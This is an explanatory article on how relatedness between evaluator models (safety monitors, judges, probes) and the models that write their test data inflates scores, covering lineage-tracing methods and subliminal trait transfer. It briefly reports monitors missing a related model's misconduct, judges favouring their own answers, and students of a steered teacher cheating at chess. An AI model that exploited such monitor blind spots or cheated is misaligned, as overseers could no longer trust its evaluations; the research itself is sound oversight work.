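# Relatedness between evaluator models and model-generated test data as hidden leakage

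## Evaluators, generators and leakage

Companies that develop large language models use other language models to test them. These evaluators may grade a model's answers or screen its conversations for misuse, and often a model has also written the test material. If the evaluator and the model that wrote the material derive from the same earlier model, or learned from the same data, part of the score may come from that relatedness, and the score may not hold on material from other sources.

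Suppose a developer builds a safety monitor, a program that reads transcripts of an AI agent's work and flags the harmful ones. The developer makes it by further training a model from family A (a family is one company's line of models, such as GPT or Qwen). Real transcripts of agents doing harm are scarce, so the developer has another family A model write harmful and harmless test transcripts. The monitor sorts them almost perfectly. A customer now wants to use it on agents that run on a model from family B, made by a different company. The test result can't establish how well the monitor will do on those agents, because a family A model wrote every test transcript.

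Real benchmarks come close to this. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents under attack, with harmless transcripts for comparison. They took the opening material from earlier benchmarks and used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to generate everything else, including the output of the tools that the agent called. They also tested the same Gemma model as one of the monitors. They recognized the problem and reran their main monitors on models from other families, including Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude. The transcripts still came from a single generator, which they list as a limitation.

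### The roles

The evaluator is the model, or the classifier built on one, that scores or flags outputs. The generator is the model that wrote the test items or the responses in them. A labeller is a model that supplies the reference labels, the answer key used to check the evaluator's verdicts. It also counts as a generator, because its judgements become part of the test data. The target is the model whose ability or behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure. The developer's test has no separate target, because it measures the monitor itself.

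One model can be generator, target and evaluator at once. In a machine translation experiment in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote source texts, translated the texts of all three models and graded the translations.

The overlap can also be less obvious. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of a Llama model to recognise high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The test conversations came from outside datasets and were mostly natural rather than synthetic, but GPT-4o labelled them. Its interpretation of "high stakes" therefore affected both what the classifiers learned and the labels used to grade them. Hand labels for part of the test data agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which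 makes the overlap less worrying in this case.

Four kinds of evaluator are common in this field. A judge is a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. A text detector estimates whether a person or a model wrote a passage. A monitor flags anything harmful in an interaction, and may be a general-purpose model with suitable instructions or a model trained for the job. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

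Developers can build evaluators and generators using fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, the base model, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Synthetic data is text that a model wrote, whether for training or for testing. A single system can combine these methods. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes safety classifiers that are language models fine-tuned on synthetic data. One model writes queries along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and translation and paraphrase then multiply the examples.

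### Why models write the tests

Researchers generate test data with language models mostly for practical reasons. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) used a language model to produce test items by filling in the variables of a template, and justified the method as scalable, inexpensive and easy to repeat. The pressure to generate tests this way has since grown. Xu and colleagues point out that new models exhaust a benchmark within months of its release, while a test set curated by people is slow and expensive to build.

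Model-generated data is also useful in safety testing because well-behaved models seldom produce the behaviour that an evaluator has to catch. The Qwen Team (2025) used base models without safety training to write unsafe responses for its own safety classifier, as described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Synthetic transcripts also spare people from reading harmful text in bulk, and the agents in them touch no real accounts or systems. Automated tools for generating this data existed by 2026. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) draws its alignment scenarios from two of them, Bloom and Petri, and adds some written by hand.

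### Two ways to score an evaluator

Suppose the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Four harmful transcripts get 90, 80, 60 and 30. Five harmless ones get 70, 40, 20, 15 and 10.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful transcripts at 90 and 80 each score above all five harmless ones, the one at 60 scores above four, and the one at 30 scores above three. That makes 17 pairs out of 20, an AUROC of 0.85.

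Anyone who runs a monitor also has to pick a threshold and deal with the alarms. Calculating the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate requires first deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. If the customer tolerates one false alarm per five harmless transcripts (20%), the threshold can be set at 50, and the monitor catches three of the four harmful transcripts (75%). If the customer tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 70, and the detection rate drops to 50%.

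Real limits are much tighter than 20%, because misuse is rare. Among 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 harmful ones, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly under such a limit. McKenzie and colleagues used one type of probe for most of their experiments, and its average AUROC was above 0.95 on their development data. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

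The threshold can also fail when the source of the transcripts changes. Suppose the nine transcripts had come from family B and the monitor had scored each one 15 points higher. Their order would be the same, and so would the AUROC. But at the old threshold of 50, the harmless transcript that scored 40 would now score 55 and set off an alarm, doubling the false-alarm rate to 40%. A threshold can miss its intended false-alarm rate even without a change of family. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set theirs to give 5% false alarms on a calibration set, but one probe flagged 19% of the safe responses in the test.

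### Ordinary leakage

In machine learning, leakage usually means that a model had access to information it should not have had. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, cites a standard definition by Kaufman and colleagues, in which leakage is information about the answer that would not legitimately be available when the model makes its prediction. For language models, leakage is commonly called contamination, and *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) applies that term to any leaked signal about the correct label of even one test example.

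The simplest case is overlap between the training and test data. If 200 of the developer's test transcripts had also ended up in the training set, the monitor could get them right from memory, and the score would overstate how well it handles new ones. Sharma tested this on tabular data by copying a fifth of the test rows, labels included, into the training set. AUROC rose on seven of eight datasets. Other leaks made hardly any difference, such as using the test rows, without their labels, to compute the averages for rescaling the data. A leak therefore matters to the extent that it carries useful information about the answers and the model can exploit it. Sharma suggests auditing by pathway, which means asking what information from the test set can reach the fitted model and how directly.

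Whether something counts as a leak also depends on the purpose of the test. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that in machine learning generally, leakage may not matter if nobody expects the model to work on new data. For evaluators, a workable definition is that leakage is information that is shared between building an evaluator and testing it but will be missing in the use the score is meant to predict. The developer's test therefore leaks when the customer runs agents of family B, but it would be fair in this respect if the customer ran family A, because whatever the monitor gains from the family resemblance would still be present in use.

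### Two hidden forms

Leakage can get into the developer's test without a single shared transcript, by two routes.

Leakage can enter through the training data when the model that generates the test items is related to the models that wrote the evaluator's training examples. For example, a model of family A might write the training transcripts for a monitor, and in the harmful ones the agent tends to announce its plan before acting. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever separates harmful from harmless examples, so the monitor comes to rely on the announcement. If a sibling model with the same habit then writes the test, the monitor does well, but an agent of family B that does the same damage without announcing it may go undetected. This happens only if the habit differs between harmful and harmless transcripts, since a favourite word that is equally common in both doesn't help the monitor tell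 them apart.

Leakage can also occur through the base model, when the generator is related to the model from which the developer built the evaluator, regardless of who wrote the training examples. Even if people had written every training transcript, the monitor would still have started as a model of family A, with that family's learned predictions about how text continues. It may pick up finer distinctions in text that it could have generated itself. It could also give a related model's misconduct a low suspicion score because the misconduct looks unremarkable to it. Judges have a version of this problem that involves a third model, the target, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named in *Preference Leakage*.

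Leakage through the monitor's training data and leakage through its base model need different fixes. Training the monitor on new data from unrelated sources would remove the first kind but leave the base model unchanged. If only the base model were replaced, the monitor would still learn the same habits from the same training examples.

An evaluator can be related to the model that generates its test data through both its base model and its training data. The Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3 models. Part of its training data consists of unsafe responses that an earlier Qwen model wrote, and several Qwen models voted on the labels for examples that had none. The data also includes text by people and by DeepSeek models. Guan and colleagues later tested Qwen3Guard on responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where it did very well. This is the right test for someone who plans to deploy that Qwen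 model, but it doesn't show how much of the performance would carry over to another model family, because it included no second generator for comparison.

### Why a search for duplicate text finds neither

The usual defence against contamination is to search the training data for copies of the test items. Typical methods look for long runs of identical text, such as 13 words or 50 characters in a row. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested several developers' published methods on pairs of training and test items that posed the same programming problem in different words. No single method removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs.

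Leakage through the training data is harder still to find this way, because the two transcripts may cover different subjects, such as a phishing email and deleted backups. They share a model family's style of writing about such incidents, which can persist even when the wording is completely different. Similarly, proteins can share an ancestor even when few of their amino acids match, so many biologists now split their data by ancestry. When leakage comes through the base model, the link is in the monitor's weights, and the fine-tuning data may contain no trace of it.

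Resemblance does not always raise a score, though. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the training texts that most resembled the items of one reasoning benchmark without duplicating them, and its accuracy barely changed. This result may not carry over to evaluators, because the model was solving problems rather than judging or flagging text, but it is a reason to measure the effect of relatedness instead of assuming it.

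Some evidence suggests that text can carry traces of its author that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. This worked only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. The effect also seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, in open models, it appeared or disappeared depending on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it generally faded when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing.

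The developer's monitor does not need such an unusual channel, since anyone who reads the transcripts can see an agent announcing its plan. But readers can't recognise the announcement as a habit of family A until they compare it with transcripts from other model families. To choose the right comparison, the developer needs to know which model wrote each transcript and what that model and the monitor's base model descend from. Cloud and colleagues similarly think that safety evaluations in general may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour.

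## What makes two models related, and how relatedness is measured

Two models are related if a link through descent or training data makes them behave more alike than unrelated models of equal ability. One model may have started from the other's weights, been trained on the other's outputs, or been trained on the same text. A family name such as Qwen reflects only some of these links.

### Kinds of relatedness

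The relationship is closest when one model fills both roles, for example when a monitor and the writer of its test transcripts run on the same weights with different instructions. A compressed copy still counts as the same model. Developers often save memory by storing weights with fewer bits (quantization), which changes behaviour only slightly.

A model fine-tuned from another comes next, since it starts from the other's weights. Merging also passes on weights, by combining those of two or more models into a single model.

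Distillation is a form of descent in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so the two can differ in size and design.

Models in one series, such as the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, can't have started from the same weights because they differ in size, but the same team built them in the same period. Successive series from one developer, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, are usually slightly less closely related. The weakest relation is between models from separate organisations that share training data, such as the Pile, a large public collection of text that several groups have used.

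A shared architecture, meaning the same layout of layers and connections, doesn't make two models related in this sense. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied image generators, including Playground v2, which has the same architecture as another model, SDXL, but was trained from scratch. Playground v2's images were as far from SDXL's as from those of two older model families.

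Models can also be similar without common descent. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, and whose errors are independent, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Unrelated models may also choose the same plausible wrong answer. Functional similarity includes agreement from any cause, so it is evidence of relatedness only to the extent that it exceeds what unrelated models of the same ability would show. It is hard to find models that are certainly unrelated, because many developers don't disclose their training data. Researchers usually have to use pairs with no documented relationship.

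### A model with two parents

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is hard to assign to a single family because its weights descend from a Qwen model and its fine-tuning data came from a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, on responses written by DeepSeek's own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

Two groups of researchers traced this model's origins and named different parents, and both were correct because they were looking for different things. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, looked for the source of the weights. They compared the model's predicted next words with those of 33 other models and found Qwen2.5-Math-7B the closest; DeepSeek-R1 was not among their candidates. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, looked for the source of the training text.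 They compared the model's writing style with that of possible teachers and picked DeepSeek-R1.

Leakage can come through a model's base or through its training data. If a monitor is built on a Qwen model that was trained on R1's outputs, it is related through its base to any test that a Qwen model wrote, and through its training data to any test that R1 wrote. A developer who avoids only one of the two as a test generator can still get leakage through the other.

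A family tree can't represent this, because it allows each model one parent. The problem goes deeper than the drawing, as a small calculation shows. Take Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the two models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning each of them on R1's responses. Suppose that different base weights put 3 units of distance between two models, and that a difference in R1 training adds 1. The four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, with these total distances:

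- each base with its own distilled version: 1 + 1 = 2
- the two bases together, and the two distilled versions together: 3 + 3 = 6
- each base with the other base's distilled version: 4 + 4 = 8

A tree that joins four points has a central branch with two points at each end. Two of the three pairings each cross that branch twice, so the two largest totals are equal in any tree. Here they are 6 and 8, so no tree has these distances. A tree could fit only if either the base weights or the R1 training made no difference.

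A network in which a model can have several parents avoids the problem. For merged image generators, Chen and colleagues instead placed each merged model on a scale between its two parents, with 0 at one parent and 1 at the other.

### Comparing next words

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows its method from population genetics. Geneticists can compare two populations by checking how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each. *PhyloLM* treats each model as a population, each piece of unfinished text (a context) as a gene, and the possible next tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) as that gene's alleles.

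The researchers took lines from mathematics and coding datasets and cut them off after 20 to 100 characters. They settled on 128 such contexts, with 32 continuations of each from every model. Where two models split words into tokens differently, they compared the first four characters of the continuation instead of the first token. The similarity of two models is then

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

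where P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's samples that continue context g with token a, and the sums run over all contexts and tokens. The distance is −log S.

Suppose there is one context, which model 1 continues with "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25% of the time, while model 2 does the reverse. The numerator is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the denominator is 0.625, so the similarity is 0.6 and the distance is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Identical models have a distance of 0, and the distance grows without limit as the overlap approaches zero.

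A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. For five models of the Mistral family, the tree's branching matched their documented history. The method needs only text sampled from each model, using about 4,100 short queries, so Yax and colleagues were able to apply it to 111 open and 45 closed models. It detects similarity, from which any ancestry must be inferred. Neighbour joining also produces a tree from any set of distances, even when no tree fits them, as in the four-model example above.

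A tree of this kind groups models but gives no standard for how similar a parent and child, or two unrelated models, should be. Wu and colleagues built such a standard from 32 open models whose history is at least partly public. They ran 250 prompts through each model and listed its 20 most likely next tokens, read off shortly before the final layer. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. Two lists that share 8 tokens have 32 different tokens between them, so their overlap is 0.25. Because some tokens are common whatever the prompt, they also measured the overlap between lists from different prompts and subtracted it.

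| Documented relationship | Pairs | Overlap | Overlap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from the other model | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes from one series | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive series from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models with the same data and no shared weights rank highest, which is not quite what the list of kinds would suggest. This is partly because the three pairs in the second row are all R1 distillations with their bases, and distillation from R1, a second parent, had already made each model less like its base. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a more ordinary parent and child, overlapped by 0.81 before correction, the highest figure for any two models in the pool.

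The top row is based on three pairs of Pythia models, which also share a tokenizer and training recipe. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at other models trained on the Pile, this time comparing final outputs. RWKV-4, despite its different type of architecture, had a corrected overlap of 0.43 with Pythia, as high as the overlap among the Pythia models. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and uses another tokenizer, reached 0.35, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship. Choosing an evaluator from a different company therefore does not guarantee independence.

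Like PhyloLM, TokenPrint measures similarity. It is better at finding a model's close relatives than its exact parent. For five R1 distillations, the true base was always among the two closest models but ranked first only once. With the true base removed from the candidates, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. The score ranges for different relationships also overlap, so one pair's score can't prove how the two models are related. The main version needs access to a model's internals. A reduced version that uses only the five most likely output tokens distinguished pairs within a lineage from other pairs about as well, with an AUROC of 0.87. It could therefore work through an interface that reveals those tokens.

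### Testing for a particular ancestor

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gives auditors a list of likely ancestors, called the provenance set, with a known error rate. The test measures the distance between the target model and each candidate on many prompts. It then shuffles these distances among the candidates 1,000 times to check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all candidates were equally distant. If so, the test adds that candidate to the provenance set and runs again on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes.

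With enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate chosen in advance. Qiu and colleagues set α to 5% and drew their test cases from 455 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The test can run on text outputs alone and can handle several ancestors, which a family tree often cannot.

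The guarantee limits missed ancestors but not false ones. A sibling of the target, or a model trained on the same data, can also stand out and enter the set. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set is almost certain to be exactly right if every ancestor is closer to the target than every other candidate. This condition was easy to meet in their experiments because they picked the other candidates at random from unrelated models. Wu and colleagues found that two of the R1 distillations were each closer to the instruction-tuned sibling than to the true base, which violates the condition.

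Heavy fine-tuning can also remove the evidence that one model descends from another. Chen and colleagues traced lightly modified image generators and merges to their base models in 551 of 576 sets of images, but heavy style fine-tunes in only 1 of 360. The heavy fine-tunes also descended from their base models, but they kept almost none of the resemblance that the test relied on.

Qiu and colleagues also define an ancestor as a model from which the target was made by fine-tuning, quantization or similar changes. Identifying a teacher that supplied only text, such as R1, requires a different test. SCOUT, the method of Jang and colleagues, replaces each word in a response with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. The counts reflect how a model builds its sentences, whatever the subject. SCOUT averages them into a profile for each candidate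 teacher, drops the patterns that all candidates use about equally, and measures how far the suspect's responses are from each profile. Because some candidates have such a typical style that most text looks close to theirs, SCOUT also compares the suspect's distance from a profile with the other candidates' distances from it.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two R1 distillations, their two Qwen bases, and twelve models that other developers had made from the distillations. On all four sets of prompts, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of the distillations and all twelve descendants, and did not identify it as the teacher of either base. An earlier method that also used parts of speech identified only one of the twelve from conversation prompts. Ten of the descendants had been trained further without any new R1 responses, so a teacher's style can outlast later changes. SCOUT needs only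 text from the suspected model and the candidate teachers. Its result is evidence of descent through training data only if the real teacher is among the candidates. SCOUT can also return no match, which doesn't show that the model had no teacher.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, computed a p-value for the same kind of claim. They fine-tuned 50 Llama models on reasoning written by a Qwen teacher and 50 on plain reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. A single response was weak evidence, with an AUROC of at most 0.67, but combining 500 responses separated the two groups perfectly. The method can work from generated text alone, but the auditor has to know some of the questions in the suspect's training data and how the suspect was trained, so that the comparison models can be trained the same way. Auditors will rarely have this information about another company's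 model.

### Comparing mistakes and style

An evaluator may share blind spots with a generator whatever their ancestry, so for some purposes functional similarity is the more useful thing to measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and used it to study how judges treat models similar to themselves. It compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

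CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these would agree. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, expected agreement equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1). A result of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely.

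Suppose two models each answer 8 of 10 four-option questions correctly. Both miss question 9 and choose the same wrong option. One also misses question 8 and the other question 10. They agree on 8 of the 10 questions, so observed agreement is 0.8. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653. CAPA is therefore 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. If they had chosen different wrong options on question 9, observed agreement would fall to 0.7 and CAPA to about 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so it is 0.375 in both cases.

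CAPA needs each model's answers and the answer key, and it is more precise with the models' probabilities for each option. It can't distinguish descent from other causes of agreement. Expected agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive and that errors fall on random questions. If a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, two unrelated models may both choose it, which raises their CAPA.

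Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting answers by using the other models in their study to estimate how often two models would make the same mistake by chance. They wanted to know whether ordinary writing could predict which models share errors. Their measure relies on file compression. Software compresses a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined end to end, then

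distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, their distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6.

The length of the responses and the characters they contain also affect this distance. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which keeps the length and characters but destroys the order. They then used regression to subtract the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could predict. They call the remainder inferred generative-process diversity. It is high when the order of two models' text differs more than the text's length and characters would predict.

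The researchers computed this measure for 38 models from repeated responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and tested the same models on ten benchmarks. More diverse pairs gave the same wrong answer less often. With ability and difference in meaning held constant, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the benchmark's own interval excluded zero on only four. The effect is modest, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The average correlation shrank to −0.106 when a stronger language model was used to measure differences in meaning, and it also weakened with simpler compression programs such as gzip.

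The measure may still have some practical use. Tieman and Markou selected panels of five models for high diversity and had each panel vote. These panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar ability. The method requires only text, plus an answer key if someone wants to check its predictions. Despite its name, the measure detects similarity in outputs, and any explanation of the process behind them is a guess.

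### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that appears unrelated to it. In the standard example, Cloud and colleagues used number sequences to pass on a love of owls. The trait passed only between models with the same or closely matched bases, and did not pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student. If that condition held generally, hidden traits would be a risk only where the generator and evaluator shared a base.

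*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how number sequences can pass a trait between models with the same base. Instructing a teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a student to imitate those numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction, and if the student has the same base, that direction also represents loving the animal. A different model represents the animal in a different direction, so training on the numbers doesn't have the same effect. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

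Models with a common base can pass on skills and behaviors as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, they steered a teacher into cheating at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

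Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on, but later work contradicts this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and found that smaller add-ons produced stronger transfer. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time, though it could also acquire the preference from far more data.

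A common base is also not strictly necessary for transfer through number sequences, but without one the effect is usually small. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with public training histories, so they could vary the starting weights, the data and the architecture. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students beat every control, and their probability of naming the animal was typically 35 percentage points higher than that of a matching control. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% beat every control, typically by less than one point. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture, 14% beat every control, typically by 2.5 points.

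Transfer through other kinds of training data depends less on a shared base model. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. These probabilities include those for the word "bear", so the signal was not entirely hidden. In a related version of the experiment that excluded animal names, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

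Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced hidden effects without any teacher-written text. They took an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers and kept the pairs that a model instructed to show some trait would favour most. Each pair is only faintly correlated with the trait, but thousands of them add up, and the effect carried over to other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this method from classical subliminal learning because its effects reach different student models. When a teacher's ordinary written answers pass on a trait between families, the text may simply contain clues to the trait. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading it.

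A developer can't rule out hidden transfer just because the model that wrote the training data and the evaluator's base model come from different families. But for data as bare as number sequences, a shared base model remains the main risk factor. Most of the cross-family evidence concerns simple traits in small models, such as animal preferences, rather than an evaluator's judgement.

A model may also inherit a trait that a comparison of outputs would miss. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same Qwen model trained on numbers written by the previous generation. The first generation mentioned owls in 56% of its answers about animals and the tenth in 21%. When the researchers removed the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, the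 tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its activations were still shifted towards the original teacher's on every prompt.

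## What counts as an inflated score

Inflation is the amount by which an evaluator's score on items from a related model exceeds the score predicted from its general skill and the items' general difficulty. If the evaluator does worse than predicted, inflation is negative. If a monitor does well on a related model's transcripts only because it is a good monitor, or because any monitor would find those transcripts easy, its score is not inflated.

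Statisticians call this kind of effect an interaction, because it depends on the pairing of evaluator and generator. A simple model, measured from the average of all scores, is

score = evaluator effect + generator effect + relatedness effect + error

The evaluator effect is how well the evaluator does across all generators. The generator effect is how easy the generator's items are for all evaluators. The relatedness effect is the inflation, and it applies only where evaluator and generator are related. Error covers chance variation in the sample of items and any quirk of a particular pair that is not due to descent or training data.

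The same equation works for judges, but its terms mean different things. A monitor's AUROC measures the monitor, whereas a judge's grade measures the model that wrote the answer. For a judge, the evaluator effect is therefore leniency, the generator effect is the quality of the answers, and the relatedness effect is favouritism. Researchers call favouritism towards a judge's own answers self-preference or self-bias, and favouritism towards the answers of related models family bias.

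### A two-by-two example

Suppose families A and B each supply one monitor and one set of test transcripts, and testers run both monitors on both sets. They get these AUROCs:

| | Transcripts from A | Transcripts from B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Monitor B | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The naive measure of monitor A's inflation is its score on A's transcripts minus its score on B's, 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07. But A's transcripts may be easier than B's, which would widen this gap without any inflation. Easier transcripts from A would also narrow monitor B's gap, 0.91 − 0.90 = 0.01, by the same amount. Averaging the two gaps cancels the difference in difficulty and gives 0.04.

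Averaging by cell gives the same answer. The related cells average 0.93 and the unrelated cells 0.89. Each monitor and each set of transcripts appears once in each average, so the monitors' skill and the transcripts' difficulty can't explain the difference of 0.04.

The four scores aren't enough to determine which monitor has more inflation. If A's transcripts are easier than B's by an amount d, monitor A's inflation is 0.07 − d and monitor B's is 0.01 + d, which add up to 0.08 whatever d is. With d = 0.03, each monitor has 0.04, but with d = 0.07, monitor A has none and monitor B has 0.08. The testers need a further assumption to fix the value of d. If they assume the transcripts are equally hard, inflation is 0.07 for monitor A and 0.01 for monitor B. If they assume the monitors are equally skilled, it is 0.05 for monitor A and 0.03 for monitor B.

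A monitor from an unrelated family C could replace that assumption with a measurement. If it scored 0.90 on A's transcripts and 0.87 on B's, d would be 0.03. This is one reason to use a crossed design with more than two families, in which every evaluator is scored on items from every generator.

The choice of scale also affects the measured inflation, because AUROC can't go above 1. Suppose a strong monitor scores 0.98 on easy transcripts and 0.88 on hard ones, while a weak monitor scores 0.88 and 0.50. For both monitors, moving to the hard transcripts cuts the odds of ordering a pair correctly by a factor of about seven, so there is no interaction on that scale. But if the strong monitor is related to the writer of the hard transcripts and the weak one to the writer of the easy ones, the related cells average 0.88 and the unrelated cells 0.74. Subtracting these averages gives an apparent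 inflation of 0.14 that comes entirely from the scale. Testers can guard against this by repeating the calculation on log-odds. The effect in the earlier two-by-two example is positive on both scales.

### Easy items and good answers

For monitors and text detectors, the main alternative explanation to rule out is that some generators' outputs are easier for any evaluator to catch. If the agent in a model's harmful transcripts states its plans openly, related and unrelated monitors will both do well on them. A high score from the related monitor alone is not enough to show inflation.

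With judges, the corresponding problem is that a strong model's answers may really be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers. The judges as a group also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so the quality of its answers explains much of that win rate.

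To remove quality from the comparison, the researchers held the answer fixed and changed the judge. They compared the rank that a judge gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average. They also made the same comparison with scores, and the three measures often disagreed:

| Judge | Competitors ranked below its own answer | Its score for its own answers minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) | Places higher than other judges ranked its answers |
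|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | 0.73 |

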